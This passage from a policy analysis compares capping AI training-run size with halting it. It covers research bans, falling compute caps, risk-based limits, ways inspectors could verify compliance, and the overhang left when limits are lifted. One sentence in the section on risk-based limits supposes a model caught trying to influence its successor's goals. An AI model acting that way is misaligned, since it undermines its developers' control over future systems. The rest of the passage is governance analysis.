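MIRI's draft agreement goes further and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative while better algorithms can make up for limits on computing.

Steady progress in training efficiency is one reason. Suppose a home computer can do 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If efficiency triples every year and memory limits are ignored, a year-long run on that computer could match Astra's run after about eleven and a half years. With tenfold yearly gains, it would take five and a half. Governments would then have to monitor private computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

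Sudden progress worries them more because it might come without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might reduce the computing needed much further.

The ban would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

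The comparison with weapons research is imperfect. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials, while someone can work out a better training method with a notebook and test it on a few chips. Much of the work also resembles ordinary mathematics and software engineering, so a ban broad enough to leave no gaps would also cover harmless research. Keeping track of the researchers would give governments a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but much weaker if it is decades away.

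A research ban also fits awkwardly with a cap at today's level. Under MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, few companies would be training frontier models anyway. Companies could still do very large runs under a cap of 10²⁷, but the ban would restrict them to old methods. They could update a model's knowledge or adapt it to a new market, but would have little else to do with their research chips.

### A cap that falls as methods improve

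A government could leave research free and lower the cap each year instead, much as in Miotti's treaty. If efficiency triples every year, the cap that holds effective compute constant after t years is

10²⁷ / 3ᵗ FLOP

The gain is hard to know. The table shows what happens if the government always assumes threefold growth but the true figure is higher. The 3.5-fold estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and the tenfold figure is a guess at the effect of automated research. The last three columns give the largest permitted run's effective compute as a multiple of Astra's.

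| Years | Permitted run (FLOP) | True growth 3-fold | True growth 3.5-fold | True growth 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 1.6 | 37 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 2.2 | 410 |

A small error in measuring efficiency does little harm for several years, but a large one makes the falling cap nearly useless. The government would therefore need to measure efficiency often, and from inside the companies. A company that found a better method would have a strong reason to hide it, because reporting it would lower the cap for everyone, while keeping it secret could let the company build a better model than its rivals.

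The rule could also be too strict. Some inventions save much more computing in large runs than in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. If the government measured the gain at the frontier and then required everyone to use smaller runs, part of the gain would disappear and new models would be worse than the old ones. Companies would probably keep their old models and train them further, so the cap would have to limit further training as well.

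Customers might still benefit. If developers shrink a model and its training data in equal proportion, dividing the training operations by three divides the number of parameters by about 1.7. A new model could then match the old one and cost around 40% less to run. Cheaper models would also let people who misuse them do more for the same money.

The threshold for monitoring would have to fall too. To give the same protection against threefold yearly progress, MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites would have to fall below two chips after two years and below one chip after three. A falling cap would therefore require monitoring private computers, the same problem that led MIRI to propose a research ban.

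### Limits tied to risk

These rules all restrict things that contribute to danger, but the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the danger directly if governments could do that well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit such as 1% a month.

Such a limit could cover anything that made a model dangerous, including extra post-training or a large team of agents. It would also reward companies for reducing risk in ways that don't count under a size cap, such as using a less efficient but safer method, or withdrawing a model that they caught trying to influence its successor's goals. A company that could show its next model was safe could continue without slowing down.

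The 1% figure comes from an example in which an unrestricted race carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together reach

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a risk of 1% a month for each company is enormously high. That is about 14,000 in a billion per hour, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

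A monthly limit also lets the total risk build up over time. If the three companies took three years instead of 18 months and stayed at the limit throughout, the total risk would rise to 66%. Slowing down would help only if it also lowered the monthly risk. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total as well, or companies might have a reason to hurry through the dangerous period.

There is no agreed way to calculate these risks, and companies would press assessors for low figures. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if the limit were a fixed share of computing. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he disagrees with Amodei about making safety thresholds the main tool at this stage and would limit research computing instead.

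The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes something between the two. Regulators would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move computing and staff to new applications or to safety work. The plan would burden companies very little before then, but it would work only if someone noticed in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

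### When the additions cost as much as a halt

Any further limit that stops models from improving also removes the main commercial advantage of a cap over a halt. In the earlier example, the company lost 5 in the second year of a cap and 43 in the second year of a halt. Adding an effective research ban to the cap would raise that year's loss to about 43. A cap lowered accurately enough to stop improvement would raise it almost as much, though the company would save some money by running smaller models.

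A waiting period costs much less and a 15% limit might even raise income for a while, but both would let models keep improving. Some combination of limits might hold back dangerous abilities without restricting profitable ones, which is the appeal of limits based on risk. But this would be hard to do for automated research, because it relies on skills that customers also pay for.

The faster training methods improve, the smaller the share of progress a cap would prevent. When runs grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a cap would have removed about 58% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cap would remove 40%, and at fortyfold growth only 29%. Further limits would have to restrain the remaining growth, but they could not replace the cap entirely, because a company using old methods could still improve its models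 by making them larger.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one company could begin on its own. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody else followed, it would start training again. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on one definition for a whole industry. A cap combined with a research ban and a limit on research computing would require a company to make much the same changes, but under rules set by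 someone else.

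## Is a cap harder to check than a halt?

At a known data centre, a cap is harder to check than a halt, because inspectors have to measure every large training run instead of confirming that there is none. At a hidden data centre, a halt is harder to check, because breaking a cap set at today's level takes a very large cluster of chips, while a much smaller one could break a halt.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a company declares follows the rules, and that the company has declared all its computing. The table covers the first task.

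| Regime | What an inspector must establish at a known site | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips off | The chips are not running | Power use, and a look at the disconnected machines |
| Halt, with existing models still served | The chips are serving customers and not training | Patterns in power use and network traffic |
| Size cap at today's level | No model has received more than 10²⁷ FLOP of training | Training logs, the site's capacity and the history of each model |

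*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats switching off the chips as a last resort for governments that do not trust any finer check. A shutdown is the easiest rule for a rival country's inspectors to verify and the most expensive for companies.

The second row applies to a halt on all training. A halt with exceptions for safety research and small experiments could be harder to check than a cap, because inspectors would have to judge what each job is for.

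### Telling training from serving

About once a second during a large training run, thousands of chips pause their calculations to exchange results. This makes the site's power use rise and fall in a rhythm that serving a model to customers does not produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole data centre could pick up the rhythm. On simulated data, five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most successful disguise tested went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of cases, and it raised the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

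A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors used it to monitor 100 sites, they would investigate about one false alarm every ten days.

A sensor on a single chip can be more precise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 running a very small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings.

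Network traffic gives a second signal. Copies of a model in training must keep sending each other corrections to their parameters, while copies that serve customers can work separately. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each group of machines needs to exchange about 100 billion bytes a second in training and about a million in serving. Limiting traffic to a rate between these two would allow serving but make large-scale training impractically slow.

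Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype had only four chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while serving text sent about 10 kilobytes and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte a second separated training from serving. They think a company could install such monitoring with a few person-weeks of work. But the prototype relies on the company's own software to report the traffic accurately. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because most of that work is generating attempts, much like serving customers.

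Companies could also build sites suited only to serving models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes groups of machines with just enough memory and outside bandwidth to serve models up to a fixed size. For a model with an estimated six trillion parameters, one group might be a rack of 72 chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such limits as achievable in the near term if built into the equipment around the chips, but speculative if built into the chips themselves.

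All these tools are more useful under a halt. Under a cap, some large-scale training is legal, so detecting it does not by itself reveal a violation. Inspectors could still use the tools to rule out sites that only serve customers and concentrate on the others.

### Counting operations and linking runs

Some sites are too small to break a cap alone. At the rate assumed earlier for Astra, 100,000 recent chips need 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A site would need roughly 42,000 such chips to reach that total within nine months, about the longest worthwhile run. Inspectors at a smaller site would not have to count operations if they could confirm that the site was not sharing a run with another.

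For larger sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting. Inspectors add up the computing used for a company's declared activities, counting only those they have checked, and compare the sum with what the company's chips could have done. If too little is left over for an illegal run, the company has complied. The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take less than a year to prepare.

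One difficulty is that chips often repeat operations to save memory. In one paper's example, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Frontier Model Forum's counting rules exclude such repeats. Under those rules, a company could correctly declare 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.2 × 10²⁷, and an inspector who relied on power readings would conclude that it had broken the cap. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities like this create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for closing them without discouraging safety work.

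Even with an agreed definition, the count would have a margin of error. If it could be wrong by 20% either way, inspectors could not be sure whether a run between roughly 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP had exceeded the cap. At Astra's pace, a run would spend about 46 days in that range. Under a halt, a large run would be a violation from its first day.

Inspectors must also decide which runs belong to one model, because a developer may stop training a model and resume months later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that runs declared as unrelated might be parts of a single larger one. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Inspectors could then add up the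 total for the finished model by following the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began.

On-chip metering would provide almost exactly the information needed to check a cap, but the hardware does not exist. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

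Until then, inspectors would depend on company records and staff. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips needs such audits. For a size cap, the reports would also need to list individual training runs, a detail he does not include. Otherwise, auditors could not distinguish a company that spent 64% of its computing on hundreds of small research runs from one that spent the same share on a single run over the cap.

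No government yet has a system for independently checking how much compute a training run uses. Ansari finds that the European Union's rules, Britain's voluntary approach and the revoked American executive order all relied on companies' own figures, without an independent technical check. Developers' other public claims are also hard to confirm. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% from the information released with them.

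Placing inspectors inside the companies would require no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving them read-only access to code, internal messages, work records and computing logs, and letting them question staff. They would be well placed to link runs, since a company's plans and code usually show which earlier model a run continues. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are a small precedent. The public had to take most of METR's evidence on trust, and would have to do the same with the findings of inspectors checking a cap.

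### How small a cluster could inspectors find?

Inspectors also need a register of chips, so that they know how much computing power to look for. New chips are fairly easy to track. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

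They then ask how small a data centre each method could find, measuring size by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

- **Satellite images** reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100s, which use 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.
- **Aircraft** take more detailed pictures but still see only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse them permission to fly.
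- **Electricity records** show a steady 10-megawatt load, but factories and between 335 and 1,325 known data centres have similar ones. At 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, a site looks like any of millions of businesses.
- **Ground sensors** for noise, vibration or electromagnetic signals have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching.
- **Sales records, informants and whistleblowers** have no clear lower limit, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

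Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner actively hides it. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The next table shows what hidden clusters of these sizes could do, assuming that each chip reaches 40% of its rated 16-bit speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
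|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 months | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 80 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 800 years | 10 months |

Exceeding a cap at today's level in a reasonable time would require hiding a site ten times as large as those satellites reliably find. Exceeding MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 1,000 hidden chips. A halt on all improvement of frontier models would be even harder to enforce, since a useful round of further training may take less computation than MIRI's ceiling.

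### Cheaper training and smaller clusters

This advantage of a cap will shrink as training becomes more efficient. Barnett says limits on training compute work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained within the limit are harmless. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions, and Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

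Suppose governments wanted to prevent anyone from secretly training a model as capable as Astra. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to train one with the methods used for Astra. For the cluster to finish in nine months, the methods would have to become about 11 times as efficient. The table shows how long that improvement would take, and how long it would take before 1,000 H100s were enough.

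| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10,000 H100s are enough | Until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Barnett thinks that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while governments could still track new chips and monitor known data centres. Either failure would come sooner under a cap than under a strict halt, because thousands of researchers would keep improving the methods that make small clusters dangerous.

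A cap would also add to the inspectors' work because the set of frontier models they have to worry about would keep growing, while under a halt it would stay fixed. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett argues that if a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor the running of models too, possibly on very small clusters. They would still have to do this if the company deleted the model, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copy remains.

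### Enforcement at home and between rivals

Within one country, a government can demand records and punish companies that falsify them. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and Ansari reports that software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. China can also build on the mandatory model registration and testing that its regulators have developed over four years (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the United States, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed new rules for frontier models and data centres. A domestic cap could therefore begin with audits and resident inspectors, and add better instruments later.

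Under an agreement between the United States and China, either government might itself be breaking the rules, a problem Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Both countries may have AI chips at military sites that they would not want a rival to enter, and neither could prove that it had no secret data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

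AI Frontiers argues that foreign inspectors would do companies little harm, because states can already steal the companies' secrets. That argument is more convincing for a halt than for a cap. Under a cap, companies would compete mainly by improving their training methods, and would strongly resist showing each new method to a rival's inspectors.

Engineers are working on checks that reveal less. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one side run an agreed calculation on its private data and prove the result is correct without revealing the data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200 chips, in which network devices copy the traffic so that inspectors can rerun part of the work and compare the results. It also describes a test by Lucid Computing in which a government-funded team looks for weaknesses.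 Amodo and Lucid Computing both develop these tools, so they have an interest in the field's success.

Technical checks are some way from large-scale use. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about the optical equipment and whether manufacturers could make enough of it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the checks until research has progressed substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

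### Fewer reasons to leave, more to argue about

The inspectors' salaries would be a small part of the cost. A thousand inspectors paid $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies could lose far more if they lost trade secrets, or if officials ordered them to stop a run while arguing about its size.

A cap gives members less reason to leave than a halt does. Their companies can keep selling new models, and a country that leaves gains only the added benefit of runs above the ceiling. Under a halt, members give up more every year, and a country that leaves can pull ahead of rivals that have stopped training. But a violation of a strict halt is much clearer, so the other members could respond sooner. Under a cap, an operation count slightly above the ceiling would give a reluctant government an excuse to wait. Drafters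 could reduce this problem by including repeated operations in the count and requiring an inspection well before the limit, at, say, 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, led to such a dispute. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many American seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The United States Senate approved the treaty, with new rules for on-site measurement, in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

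## What would build up under a cap, and what would happen when it was lifted?

While a size cap lasted, companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods, and more developers would become able to train at the permitted size. The worry is that this unused capacity, known as an overhang, would allow very fast progress once the cap was lifted. A halt would also leave an overhang, though a different one.

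### Chips that no single run may use

Companies under a cap would still have many uses for new chips. If a developer's computing power grew 2.8-fold a year, as in ronbodkin's model, the developer would have almost eight times as much after two years.

Growth may be slower than that. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, when the leading developers' growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers build chips. For now, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a company that wanted to start a huge training run on the day a cap ended could also try to rent chips from someone else.

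Under a halt, companies would need fewer new chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip production, research and staff, so developers would not find everything ready when the pause ended. Commenters on the essay replied that customers would still want to run existing models, and that earlier commitments would keep investment going for a few years. They are probably right about a two-year halt, since Anthropic, for example, cannot cancel 70% of its infrastructure contracts. The essay's argument applies better to a halt of five or ten years.

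A company with enough chips for a larger run also has to connect them at a suitable site. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product, so a threefold increase would add about six months. A company that knew when the cap would end could do this work in advance. Without an end date, it would have less reason to, because chips that serve customers can be spread across many sites.

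### Methods not yet used at full scale

Lorica reports that Anthropic has warned that companies under a limit on pre-training could spend the time finding better training methods. Whether they could use those methods immediately depends on the type of limit. Under a limit on perplexity, a company may have to leave a better method unused because it would push the company's next model past the limit. A size cap lets the company use the method immediately in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

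The part that stays unused is the extra gain that some methods bring only in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the saving rises smoothly with size, a threefold larger run would increase it by

(4 / 1.1)^(0.48 / 5) ≈ 1.13

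where 0.48 is the logarithm of 3 to base 10, and 5 is the number of tenfold steps between the two runs. A single method would thus add 13% when the cap tripled. Five such methods would together add about 80%, which is no longer negligible.

A halt would also stop the experiments that lead to better methods, so researchers would find fewer methods than under a cap. They could still work on theory and perhaps test ideas on small models. Any methods they found would build up until the halt ended, because nobody could use them in a frontier model before then.

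### More developers at the permitted size

If a cap froze the frontier, reaching it would become cheaper every year. Astra's final run cost roughly $1.1 billion at the assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. If the price per computing operation fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $540 million after two years. If training methods also became three times as efficient in that time, a developer could match Astra for about $180 million.

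Once one developer trains a model at a new scale, others can follow quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers. It projects a similar spread above 10²⁶ FLOP, from about 10 notable models by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

A cap would change what newcomers gained from this spread, though it would not cause the spread. Without a cap, the largest run might be 25 times Astra's size after two years, so a newcomer with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still be far behind. Under a cap, the same run would be as large as anyone's.

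Using as much compute as the leaders might not produce an equally good model. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At Astra's prices, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $110 million. Many companies and most governments could already afford that, yet very few can build a comparable model because the rest lack the methods. The leaders would go on improving their methods during a cap, so they could keep some of their advantage.

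The number of companies with a model like today's best would grow faster under a halt than under a cap, unless the halt also covered weaker developers.

### How long would the American lead last?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies distil American models and use methods discovered in America. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months.

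A cap on American companies alone would let them keep moving. Suppose the lead is six months. If China needs a year to close it during an American halt, then China on its own advances at half the usual American pace. With methods improving threefold a year, American companies under a cap would keep about 42% of the old pace. If China kept up the full old pace, it would draw level after

6 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 10 months

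If it moved at half that pace, it would need 6 / (0.5 − 0.42), or about 75 months. The actual time would probably be between ten months and six years, because American models would still be improving and Chinese companies could still copy them. Whatever the Chinese pace, though, the lead would last longer under a cap than under a halt.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States has a more durable advantage in its roughly ninefold lead in computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, half of which it puts into research. An American company could match that half-unit, leaving the United States with 8.5 units to run its models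 against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could go through a cap, or even a period of equality, without becoming the weaker power. They give less reason for confidence about misuse, because someone with a sufficiently dangerous model may not need many copies of it. Parrack also calls the US lead in models illusory as long as China could steal or copy them, and wants companies to use a slowdown to improve their security.

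### Would equality make a deal easier?

There is a good argument that a cap would make a halt easier to agree on later. A country that is ahead has the most to lose from a freeze, and one that is behind fears being kept there. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. If a cap brought American and Chinese models to about the same level, each government would give up less by agreeing to stop there.

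But a cap would also bring other countries and companies closer to the frontier, and each would have to join any later agreement. Barnett expects coordination to become harder as AI development spreads, because there would be more parties to satisfy. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply for the year is 90% with two parties and 54% with twelve. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts the loss of the leaders' head start as a drawback of capping training even if no sudden jump follows.

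The spread is also hard to undo, because a newcomer could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model. Barnett adds that people may come to depend on AI and companies may gain political influence, both of which would make later restrictions harder to impose. Those changes would go further under a cap than under a halt, because companies would keep releasing better products.

Equal capability helps most when only two or three parties can train at the frontier. A short cap might let China and the United States draw level before many others reached the frontier, but a long one would probably give the others time to get there too. Governments could slow them by requiring a licence for runs near the limit, but this would also protect today's largest companies from competition.

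### The first run after the cap

Suppose the computing available for the largest run triples during a two-year cap, and methods become three times as efficient. The first legal run after the cap can then use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its effective compute is

3 × 3 = 9

times that of Astra's run when the cap began. Both assumptions are cautious. If methods improved threefold every year, they alone would supply the factor of nine, and they could do far better if AI takes over research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

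Companies would have used the better methods in their capped runs, so the best model customers had the day before the cap was lifted would already have reached a level of 3. It would therefore be three times behind, rather than nine. The table compares this with other regimes. "Half as fast" means that chips and methods would each take four years to triple.

| Regime | Best run just before release | First run after release | Jump |
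|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 | 9 | None |
| Size cap | 3 | 9 | 3-fold |
| Halt, with chips and methods growing as under the cap | 1 | 9 | 9-fold |
| Halt, with both growing half as fast | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

A cap releases some of the pressure while it is in force. Lifting a halt leads to a jump at least as large as lifting a cap does, though the jump may start and end at a lower level. In either case, the first run after the limit is lifted does not exceed what companies would have reached without any limit.

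One much larger estimate came from a commenter on the overhang essay, who calculated that the largest run could be 32,000 times more powerful after a three-year pause. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold improvement in chips by an equal improvement in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The 64 assumes three generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as good at running AI as the last, but the two cards the commenter compared came out about two years apart. At that rate, chips would improve eightfold in three years. With an equal improvement in algorithms, the total would be 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. Most of that growth would also have happened without a pause.

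Developers might not catch up in one step. AI Impacts describes two extremes, in which progress after a limit ends either returns to where it would have been or continues from where it stopped at the old rate, and says the truth is somewhere in between. A company would probably do a 10²⁸ FLOP run better if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, but a company coming out of a cap would have no experience with runs above the limit. Revenue, investment and AI help with research would also have grown less than they would have without the cap.

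AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear historical example. The closest precedent for lifting a size cap may be the end of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited each battleship to 35,000 tons. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, in 1934, while the treaty was still in force, and began building her in 1937, the year after it lapsed. She took about four years to build and entered service in December 1941, whereas a training run as long as Astra's would take four months.

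### Is a jump worse than steady growth?

The case against a jump depends on how people would use the time it removes. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and everyone understands the danger better. Without a limit, developers in the example would take a year to go from level 3 to level 9 and would probably release several models on the way. After a cap, one company could go from level 3 to level 9 in a single training run, and governments, customers and safety researchers would never see the models in between.

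The essay against the overhang argument replies that this is a side effect of a pause, and that it would take strong evidence to show that it outweighs the main effect, which is delay. It could do so only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and if the models they skipped would have taught researchers something that applied to the dangerous ones. The essay calls such a fast rebound unlikely. This argument is less convincing for a size cap than for a complete pause, because a company under a cap keeps its chips running and its research team at work. One reader of the essay guessed that limiting only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

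The next table shows how long the cap in the example would delay dangerous AI. The delay depends on the effective compute at which AI becomes dangerous, measured from a starting level of 1.

| Danger begins at | Delay if developers catch up at once | Delay if the old pace resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 9 or more | None | 12 months |

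If danger begins at level 2 or 3, the cap helps while it is still in place by slowing AI's approach to the danger. If danger begins at level 6, the cap still delays it by four months, but developers pass the dangerous point in a single jump after the cap is lifted. Apart from these effects, a cap followed by full catch-up gains only the time people had to prepare with weaker models, and the value of that time depends on whether they used it well.

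Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time before it. They add that this faster progress may never come, because governments might keep the limit or lift it gradually.

### What other rules leave unused

Almost every way of slowing AI causes something unused to build up. Larsen and colleagues compare this build-up under limits on perplexity, limits on research computing, and waiting periods before companies may use new models for research. The table adds a cap on training-run size to their comparison.

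| Rule | What builds up | How it could be released |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Better methods that companies may not fully use | A larger or better run, or a leak to a developer outside the rule |
| Limit on research computing | Chips serving customers | Companies move the chips back to research |
| Waiting period | Finished models that may not yet help with research | Companies put the models to work immediately |
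| Size cap | Chips, and methods that work best in larger runs | One larger run |

Larsen and colleagues worry that someone could leak or steal the methods that build up under a perplexity limit. A rival would then gain years of research without doing the work, whereas a stock of chips is much harder to steal. They would prefer a perplexity limit that also restricted research on methods. Slightly less would build up under OpenAI's version than under a limit on all capabilities, because post-training could continue.

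A waiting period leaves the stock that can be used soonest, because the models already exist. Companies hold unreleased models even without such a rule. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's published figures include three, the newest markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

International limits could last much longer than domestic ones, so more idle computing could build up under them. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" that might produce a very fast take-off if an agreement collapsed. It proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, which would deny both sides the chips they would otherwise race with.

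### Would product revenue pay for a larger jump?

Under a cap, companies could still sell new models and use the revenue to buy chips for the first training run after the cap is lifted. AI Impacts lists revenue among the ways AI progress leads to more AI progress, because it pays for more computing and attracts investors and staff. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that slower progress at the frontier would help the leading companies commercially, whatever their motives, by giving them time to deal with the overhangs that fast-improving models have created.

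In the second year, the simplified company with 100 units of computing earned 95 under a cap and 57 under a halt. If it spent the whole difference on chips, at a cost of 1 per unit, it could add 38 units and make its first unrestricted run about 38% larger. This is well short of the threefold growth in chips assumed above, and investors would have to fund most of that growth.

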